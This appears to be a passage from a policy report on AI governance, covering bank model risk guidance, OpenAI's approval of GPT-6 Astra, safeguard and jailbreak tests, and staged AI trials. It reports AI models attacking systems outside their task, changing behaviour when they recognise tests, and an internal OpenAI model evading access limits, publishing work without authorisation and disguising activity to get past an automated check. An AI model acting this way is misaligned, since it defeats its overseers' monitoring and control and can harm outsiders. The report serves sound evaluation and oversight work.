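Banks have long had specialists check the statistical models they use to set prices, estimate losses and decide on loans. The main US guidance on this was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which people still cite as a template for AI governance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version and the accompanying handbook the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

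Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should still generally have a model validated before first using it. Validators assess the model's "conceptual soundness" (its design, assumptions and data) and compare its outputs with what later happened. These checks correspond closely to the pharmacy's tests of design and operation. A bank should have a purchased model validated even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

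The guidance also keeps "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. M-25-21 does not give a federal agency's independent reviewer that standing.

Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete. It should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider extra controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is sensible as long as it stays rare, but the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation.

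The 2026 guidance is a weaker precedent for AI than the 2011 letter's reputation suggests. It creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. It is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes it as shorter than the 2011 letter and less specific about how banks should manage model risk.

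The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. It covers a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that explains the decision to the applicant. The OCC said in April that the supervisors would soon ask for information about how banks use these newer systems. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank has to work out its own controls for the chatbot.

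### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

Frontier developers may not know what a new model can do until they have trained it, whereas a bank usually knows what its loan model is for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore has the company test capabilities first and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. The framework concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

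| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | The model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat |
| In cybersecurity | It can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practical security flaws | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal |
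| When safeguards must be sufficient | Before deployment | During development as well |

A threshold in this sense measures something close to inherent risk. OpenAI tries to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that safety training does not hide what the model can do. In one multiple-choice test on practical biology, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, declined to answer many of the questions and scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

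Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any limitations of the evidence. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

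This is the pharmacy's procedure on a much larger scale, but OpenAI sets its own pass marks, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

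A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. If the residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. Many approval forms would benefit from listing such conditions, because the official would then know when to review the decision.

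Other developers have used a similar order. OpenAI notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped protections into numbered levels. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter of the two levels then in use because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set "critical capability levels" and called for a safety case before the external launch of a model that reached one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

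### How OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, so its release was the first real test of the framework's strictest rules.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
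| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high, because Astra had probably seen information about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra's best success rate at taking full control was 31.5%. This lower score is better evidence of what the model can do with new flaws.

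OpenAI's experts also told Astra to break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system, without giving it hints. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into that release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

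Tests by the outside firm Irregular gave a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose Critical. Erring toward the higher rating was right because a wrong "High" would have meant weaker safeguards.

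The threshold changed what OpenAI's staff could do long before the public could use the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI also added alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and staff could use an Astra model internally only after it passed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

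These measures were partly a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different unreleased OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says later tests indicate that the safeguards then on the company's public products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had controls that worked but had not applied them where its researchers were running the model. A control evaluation therefore has to check both where a control applies and how well it performs.

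Whether OpenAI followed its own Critical rule is harder to judge. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI paused the work that failed its new August requirements and continued the rest. This complies with the rule if those requirements count as the specified safeguards and standards, but the framework does not describe them. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning that update on 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level.

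The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public has only a summary of that report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can see many of the scores without always seeing the scores required to pass. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cybersecurity requests, but does not give the score that would have stopped the release.

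### What the safeguard tests measured

Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. Astra has several layers of them, including training to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters that can block an answer, and restrictions on who can use its most dangerous abilities. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and check whether the model follows instructions hidden in web pages or documents it reads.

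| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | Attacks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI's severe biology jailbreaks | Attacks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests | Requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio's harmless biology requests | Requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Gray Swan's hidden instructions | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

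The jump from 10.3% to 98.2% exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would defeat its past models, so those models were certain to score badly, and such prompts tend to work less well on a new model. OpenAI reduced this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. Astra's score is therefore more informative than the comparison. It measures the model without the filters that an attacker would also have to get past.

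SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, though such answers can differ a lot in how dangerous they are. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for its predecessor. A developer could lower the first figure by letting the second rise, so an official should ask for both.

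The number of attempts matters too. If each attack had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeded would be:

1 − 0.915ⁿ

For ten attempts, that comes to 59%. This is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and the other layers would stop many of them. But it shows why a refusal rate that sounds high can be inadequate against an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI's tests of longer conversations account for this by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, gave its attackers up to 15 tries.

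OpenAI also searched for failures that its fixed tests would miss. One measured part of its automated search used the equivalent of nearly 23 years of computing on a single A100 chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms, which knew more about the safeguards than ordinary users do, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This process is closer to the pharmacy's cycle of failure, repair and retest than a single score would be. OpenAI was still testing the repairs against new attacks when it published the results.

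Some safeguards depend on who the user is. With its standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw, compared with 92% for security professionals in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. These figures show that the settings work, but they do not measure how often the vetting admits the wrong person. For Astra's most sensitive uses, that error rate may matter more than a one-point gain in the refusal score.

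The most useful test for an approving official may be one that OpenAI ran in simulated offices, because it compared the same models with and without a control. The control was a written policy on when the model should ask the user for permission, for example before a purchase. The test used vague instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
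|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy removed more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.5% with the policy and 4.3% without it. An organisation that had measured the policy on the older model and assumed the same effect on the newer one would have badly misjudged how well the control worked, even though the newer model was safer overall. This is a strong reason to retest controls whenever a vendor replaces the model behind a product.

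### Whether test results carry over to real use

A control can pass every test and still fail in real use, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Two tests of how Astra behaves when it is stuck on a difficult hacking task show how much the choice of situations matters. OpenAI planted decoy systems near the real target and checked whether the model would attack them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute simulated a task in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside its task and took malicious actions, including attacks on simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to two in 500.

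The institute's test shows that Astra sometimes attacks systems outside its task, and that a clearer instruction is a surprisingly effective control. An official who had seen only the decoy test might have concluded that Astra does not attack such systems. OpenAI cautions that the zero result in its own test is limited evidence about other situations.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The people in the study scored 0.92.

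In 2026, Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of test samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

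A model that recognises it is being tested could make the result too favourable or too harsh. It may behave well because it suspects a test, then behave worse in real use. Or it may attack a system because it has correctly worked out that the system is fake, when it might never attack a real one. The AI Security Institute does not yet know how far such recognition explains Astra's attacks in its simulation, but it points out that other developers' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going outside their task. A model that is harmless only when it correctly judges whether a system is real is therefore not safe enough to approve.

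OpenAI tried to measure the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra produced 34 serious misbehaviour flags and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, although a model may recognise a possible test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

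Test recognition is a much bigger problem for some controls than for others. Evidence of good behaviour, as in the decoy test, can be unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested. Disconnecting a network from the internet or blocking access to a payment system limits the model equally whether or not it detects a test. A filter that runs separately from the model falls in between, because it works the same way during a test but acts on output that the model could change. Officials should therefore be more willing to rely on tests of access limits and separate filters than on tests of good behaviour, and should ask which kind of evidence supports a favourable result.

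These are good reasons to limit what an official infers from a test, but they do not justify approving on a form. The form is also a prediction about real use, usually one that nobody has tried to disprove. The pharmacy's official could reasonably approve the chatbot for the languages and opening hours that the evaluator tested, and require new tests if the vendor changes the model. Even then, 500 invented questions are an imperfect substitute for the questions parents will type when a child has a fever at night, which the chain can collect only from real conversations.

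## The case for limited use before full assessment

The pharmacy chain cannot collect those real questions until it lets some parents use the chatbot. Some developers and regulators conclude that an organisation should sometimes start using a system on a small scale, under close supervision, before finishing every stage of assessment. They treat limited use as part of the assessment, because some failures appear only when real people use the system for problems that no tester thought of.

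A pharmacy chain with an AI system that answers customers' questions could start with 300 customers in one town and have a pharmacist read every answer before the customer sees it. The chain would learn how worried parents phrase their questions and how long they wait before giving up. If that went well, it could add more towns, and later let pharmacists check answers after customers have seen them. This is a staged release, in which each increase in access depends on the results of the previous stage.

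### What makes a trial defensible

A trial should involve few people, because that limits how many it can hurt. Unfortunately, a small trial is also bad at finding rare harms. If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure that affects one conversation in 20 has a 95% chance of appearing within the first 60. A failure that affects one in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 conversations, and a trial would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. A small trial is therefore a good way to discover common failures that nobody predicted, but 300 conversations without an accident are weak evidence that accidents are rare.

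The trial also needs an end date, after which use stops unless somebody decides to continue. People should be able to refuse to take part, since they may know of reasons why a mistake would hurt them more than most people. Somebody with the authority to stop the trial has to watch the results.

Stopping a system is usually easier than undoing what it has done. The chain can switch off its chatbot in a minute, but it cannot reverse the effects of a dose that a child has already swallowed. The welfare agency can repay a stopped benefit, but the claimant may have missed a rent payment by then.

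The agency could avoid most of this problem by paying every claim as usual during the trial and only recording which payments the tool and the caseworkers would have stopped. A second team would then check the flagged files thoroughly. At the error rates found earlier, 1,000 claims would produce about 20 wrongful flags. The caseworkers would miss eight of these, but those claimants would still be paid. Because no payments would stop, the agency would not learn whether people whose payments are stopped can get through by phone.

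### American and Australian exemptions

Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, exempts a federal pilot from the minimum practices for high-impact AI on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
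- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so an agency could describe a two-year trial in a large state as limited. The consent condition is also weak for a system like the benefits tool. A claimant may never "interact" with a tool that reads their file in the background, and the agency could argue that asking everyone for consent was not possible.

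A pilot is also easier to get than a waiver, because it does not require a risk assessment, a report to OMB or a public summary. This gives an agency a reason to call an ordinary launch a pilot.

Australia's exemption is much narrower. The Australian Government lets agencies run early experiments without applying its AI policy if the experiments do not risk harming anyone, do not create or worsen privacy or security risks, and do not commit the agency to the use or to design decisions that would affect it later. Once the agency is likely to go ahead with the use, it should apply the policy, even if the experiment is still running.

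The welfare agency could use this exemption to try the tool on invented claims, but probably not to test it on real claimants. The exemption therefore protects people well but does little to reveal failures that appear only in real use.

### Real-world testing in the European Union

The EU AI Act allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people before releasing it. By the legal definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, a test that meets the Act's conditions does not count as putting the system on the market or into service, so the provider can run it before the conformity assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces the conditions, which are much more specific than the American ones:

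- The national authority must approve a test plan. If it does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval.
- The test can last up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage.
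- Suitably qualified people must oversee the test.
- The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
- After a serious incident, the provider must report it and reduce the risk immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

These conditions cover most of what a defensible trial needs, but they do not limit the number of participants. The 30-day rule is a weakness because an understaffed authority could approve a dangerous plan by failing to read it. The authority can still inspect the test without warning, and the provider is liable for any damage. The welfare agency would still need its data protection impact assessment.

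The 2026 amendments extended this kind of testing to AI in more regulated products starting 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Vendors have little reason to test this way until the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Until then, a vendor can sell the benefits tool without the approved plan and claimants' consent that it would need to test the tool under Article 60.

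### Regulatory sandboxes

The Act's other route is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a provider develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision. The two agree on a plan, which can include testing on real people. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the current rules. A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act, but remains liable for damage to other people. The authority can suspend or end the testing if the provider cannot effectively reduce a significant risk.

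Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. The exit report is made public only if the provider and the authority both agree, but authorities must publish their annual reports or summaries of them.

Few providers can use a sandbox yet. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count that found only one operating in a member state, Spain, while 16 other member states had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox opened with 12 high-risk systems. The European Union has moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, and its AI Office may also set up one at EU level. The Commission's detailed rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on them.

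Supporters of regulatory sandboxes hope regulators will write better rules after seeing systems in operation. They often cite the British sandbox for financial technology. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that participants in that sandbox raised significantly more capital than comparable firms. This result is good for investors but does not show that customers were safer. Critics worry that a sandbox can make a product look officially approved while the people in the test are harmed by its failures. Marcelin adds that providers may choose the member state with the most lenient sandbox.

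### Utah's prescription pilot

The US state of Utah already has a sandbox with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive specific rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. In January 2026 the office announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up, as Deseret News (2026) reported. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, in three phases:

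| Phase | What a clinician checks |
|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Each renewal, soon after the AI has issued it |
| Three | A random sample of renewals |

The AI cannot start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

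The step from phase one to phase two matters most, because in phase two a patient may have taken the medicine before the clinician spots a mistake. The state requires "consistent safety" in phase one before this step, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) gives no figure for it. Doctors' agreement with the AI is useful evidence only if they check carefully. If they approve renewals as readily as the welfare agency's caseworkers confirm flags, the agreement rate will overstate the AI's reliability.

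After about three months, the pilot was still in phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements between doctors and the AI carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to hostile users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

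Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The pilot was still running in late May, according to Medical Economics (2026).

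The state's reply defends phase one well, but it does not address the later phases, when the AI will issue renewals before any doctor reviews them. The board's complaint about timing was also fair. A trial may have to start before all the evidence is in, but critics should still be able to see its design before it starts.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A trial inside OpenAI is the clearest example of limited use revealing failures that earlier tests had missed. In about May 2026, the company announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it within the company.

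OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that during this period the model behaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it evaded limits on its external access and published work that it was supposed to report only inside the company. In another, it disguised part of its activity to get past an automated check. Controls that judge one action at a time can miss such workarounds, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

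OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It found that models that did better on tests of this kind also behaved more safely in real use.
2. It changed the training. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.
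4. It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

OpenAI then tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

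OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that developers should therefore combine testing with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause. The case supports this because the company found a kind of failure it had not tested for, and could withdraw the model before many people came to depend on it.

But OpenAI learned about these failures only because they had happened. It quickly withdrew the model's published work, but other people had already seen it, and at least six later results cite it. The work was a harmless improvement in how to train a small language model. If the model had published private medical records instead, withdrawing them would not have undone the breach of privacy.

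It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed real use to find these failures. The unauthorised publication happened during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, and staff could perhaps have run that evaluation in a better-sealed environment. A longer test there might have revealed the same persistence without affecting anyone outside the company.

The replay is weaker evidence than the pharmacy's second test, which used 500 new questions. OpenAI replayed situations it already knew about, and it does not report how many there were or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. The model also does not always repeat the same action, so a replay without trouble may only mean that it did not attempt the misbehaviour that time. The weeks without a serious incident are reassuring, but that record depends partly on how well the new monitor detects serious incidents.

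### When a pilot becomes permanent

A three-month pilot of the benefits tool on a tenth of all claims would wrongly stop about 20 payments. If the agency gradually extended the pilot to every claim and never ended it, the tool would wrongly stop 800 payments a year, and the agency might never have completed a full assessment. This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the agency moves half its caseworkers to other jobs during the pilot. Ending the pilot would then create a backlog, so an official extends it and faces the same choice six months later.

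This objection is decisive if the pilot has no fixed end date or the agency cannot return to its old process. It is much weaker if permission expires automatically, the agency keeps enough caseworkers to manage without the tool, and nobody can extend the pilot without completing the missing assessments. The EU's limit of six months, extendable by another six, is a useful model, and M-25-21 would be safer with a similar limit.

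### When people cannot refuse

A claimant who depends on a benefit may agree to a trial of a fraud detector because refusing could look suspicious. The agency can promise that refusal has no consequences, as EU law requires, but the claimant cannot easily check. Requiring consent also distorts the trial's results, since people with false claims are the most likely to refuse.

The EU allows some law enforcement tests without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. A welfare agency could not use this exception unless its test counted as law enforcement, but the principle is sensible. If people cannot freely refuse a trial, it should not be able to harm them. The objection is therefore decisive against a trial that stops claimants' payments, but much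 weaker against one in which the agency pays every claim as usual.

Users' consent also does not cover bystanders. The staff who tried OpenAI's model knew they were using an experimental system, but the people outside the company who received its unauthorised work had not consented. If a system can affect people beyond the trial, the organisation has to contain it with technical controls, and should not start the trial until it has tested those controls.

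### When one failure is too many

Learning from mistakes through limited use is reasonable only if the mistakes are tolerable. A pharmacy could find out how often its chatbot recommends a fatal dose for a child by counting the deaths, but no official should approve that trial, even if it is small and the parents consent. A trial should not go ahead if it could cause severe or irreversible harm and no reliable control would stop that harm in time.

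If a pharmacist reads every chatbot answer before parents see it, the pharmacy chain may be able to learn from the chatbot's mistakes without passing them on. But the chain has to know that its pharmacists catch dangerous answers, so it should test them with planted errors before any customers take part. Even a trial that starts before full assessment therefore needs a control evaluation of its safeguards.

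For the most capable models, limiting the number of users may not limit the harm. A single person with access to a model that can break into hospitals or power grids could hurt thousands, whereas a wrong dose hurts one child. OpenAI warns that failures its evaluations miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks. A trial with ten users would be a poor way to test such a model's safeguards, because the first failure could be a disaster.

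## Evidence on whether screening sorts correctly and assessments are finished

Outside reviews, control tests and supervised trials protect people only if somebody recognises a dangerous proposal and then finishes examining it. A hypothetical example shows how mistakes at each stage add up. Suppose government agencies propose 1,000 uses of AI, of which 100 are high-risk. Screening catches 80 of the 100, assessment finds the main problem in 70% of those 80, and the controls work in 90% of the cases where the problem was found.

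| Stage | Success rate | High-risk uses remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Assessment | 70% | 56 | 24 |
| Controls | 90% | about 50 | about 6 |

About half of the dangerous uses are protected, although none of the three rates looks terrible by itself. The 20 that screening missed never reach a later stage, so even flawless assessments and controls would protect only 80.

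With *s*, *a* and *c* as the three success rates, the number of protected uses is:

100 × *s* × *a* × *c*

Perfect controls would protect about six more uses, perfect screening about 13 more and perfect assessment about 22 more. These agencies should therefore improve their assessments first, but they would need to know the rates to reach that conclusion.

The screening rate is the hardest to measure. If screening also sends on 90 harmless proposals, assessors will notice when they study them, but the 20 dangerous proposals are among the 830 that screening exempted from assessment. Fully assessing a random 100 of those 830 would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 20, but at 20 working days each, it would take 2,000 working days. A sample of 20 would take 400 working days and have only a 39% chance. Unsurprisingly, most of the available evidence concerns the assessments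 people started and the forms they completed, and much less of it concerns the exempted proposals.

### Low ratings in the Australian pilot

Australia's pilot of its federal AI assessment tool is one of the few trials of a screening process with published numbers. Staff volunteers from 21 agencies tried an early version of the tool between September and November 2024. They reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*.

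| How far the assessment went | Number |
|---|---|
| Ended at the threshold stage with a low rating | 22 |
| Went on to some of the later sections | 14 |
| Agency did not say | 7 |

Only two of the 43 uses received a high-risk rating. Some agencies went on to the longer assessment with a low-rated use as an exercise, so the 14 longer assessments include uses that didn't look risky.

Nobody checked whether the 22 low ratings were right. The pilot was meant to test whether people could use the form, so the organisers did not study the content of the assessments. Most of the uses were simple, exploratory and free of sensitive data, so many of the low ratings were probably correct. But the Digital Transformation Agency suggests that some staff may have known too little about the risks of AI and given low ratings to uses that needed the longer assessment. Those ratings would be the same kind of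 error as the 20 missed proposals in the invented example.

The survey responses make that suggestion plausible. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of responses to a question about particularly challenging sections mentioned the risk assessment. Staff had to answer open-ended questions about social, ethical, legal and reputational effects, some of them abstract or indirect. They also had to take planned controls into account, which made each rating harder. Participants said that officers "don't know what they don't know" about how AI can create or worsen a risk.

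People with experience in risk management, data governance or IT generally understood the reasons for the questions, while others struggled to apply them. The same use could therefore get different ratings depending on who filled in the form. The current Australian tool no longer counts new controls, but officers will still not rate a failure they have never heard of.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence for creating a central body to oversee high-risk uses, since agencies had reported only two. This inference is weak because the low count could mean either that agencies proposed few high-risk uses or that they wrongly rated some as low risk. In the second case, a central body that checked their ratings would have been more useful. The DTA left open the possibility of returning to the question if the number of higher-risk uses grows.

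### What the pilot changed

The pilot also produced some evidence that assessment is useful. About two-thirds of the survey responses indicated that the tool helped staff identify risks that their existing processes would have missed, and half indicated that it helped them manage such risks. Even some large agencies with extensive risk processes reported finding something new.

In a table of yes-or-no answers, 41% of responses indicated that completing the assessment had led to changes in the project. The table's heading gives 23 responses, but the percentages fit 22, in which case 41% is nine responses. Reported changes are a better sign than high scores for clarity or usefulness, because a team that changes its project has done more than describe it.

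The percentages do not distinguish between a team that removed a dangerous function and one that reworded a privacy notice, since both could answer "yes". Respondents had volunteered for the pilot, and five of the 21 agencies returned no survey. Thirteen of the 23 surveys concerned assessments that ended at the threshold stage. The assessment may still have been worthwhile for the other 50%, who reported no change, because a good design may not need any.

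### Why the longer assessments stopped

None of the 14 longer assessments was complete. Only a few went to an internal governance body for formal review, and none received its approval or got through legal review. Legal teams asked what exactly they were supposed to sign off. They usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and some agencies would have had to pay for outside legal advice.

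The pilot was planned for two months and ran for three. Agencies took part voluntarily, so other work often came first. They did not finish a full assessment in that time as a side task, but they might have if a project had depended on it. The current policy makes the assessment compulsory, which gives staff a much stronger reason to follow up with the lawyers.

The short assessments went far more smoothly. Staff completed the form within five working days in nearly 90% of survey responses, and about half of the assessments involved no more than four people. In one response, the assessment involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 working days. The officials included privacy, legal, fraud and cybersecurity staff and senior executives, and the software supplier also contributed.

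This difference gives even honest staff a reason to prefer a low rating. An officer hesitating between low and medium knows that a low rating could end the work this week, while a medium rating could start a process that no participant in the pilot managed to finish. The Australian instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt works against this incentive, but an agency could help more by making the longer assessment quicker, for example by telling its lawyers in advance which questions they have to answer.

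The pilot could not test whether agencies repeat an assessment after a major change, because no project changed enough during the three months to require it. Most of the evidence on the legal and governance review sections came from people who read them rather than completed them. Evidence from compulsory assessments under the current policy will take longer to arrive.

### American agencies at the April 2026 deadline

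By 3 April 2026, US agencies had to apply the minimum practices in M-25-21 to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the public inventories in which agencies describe their AI uses.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
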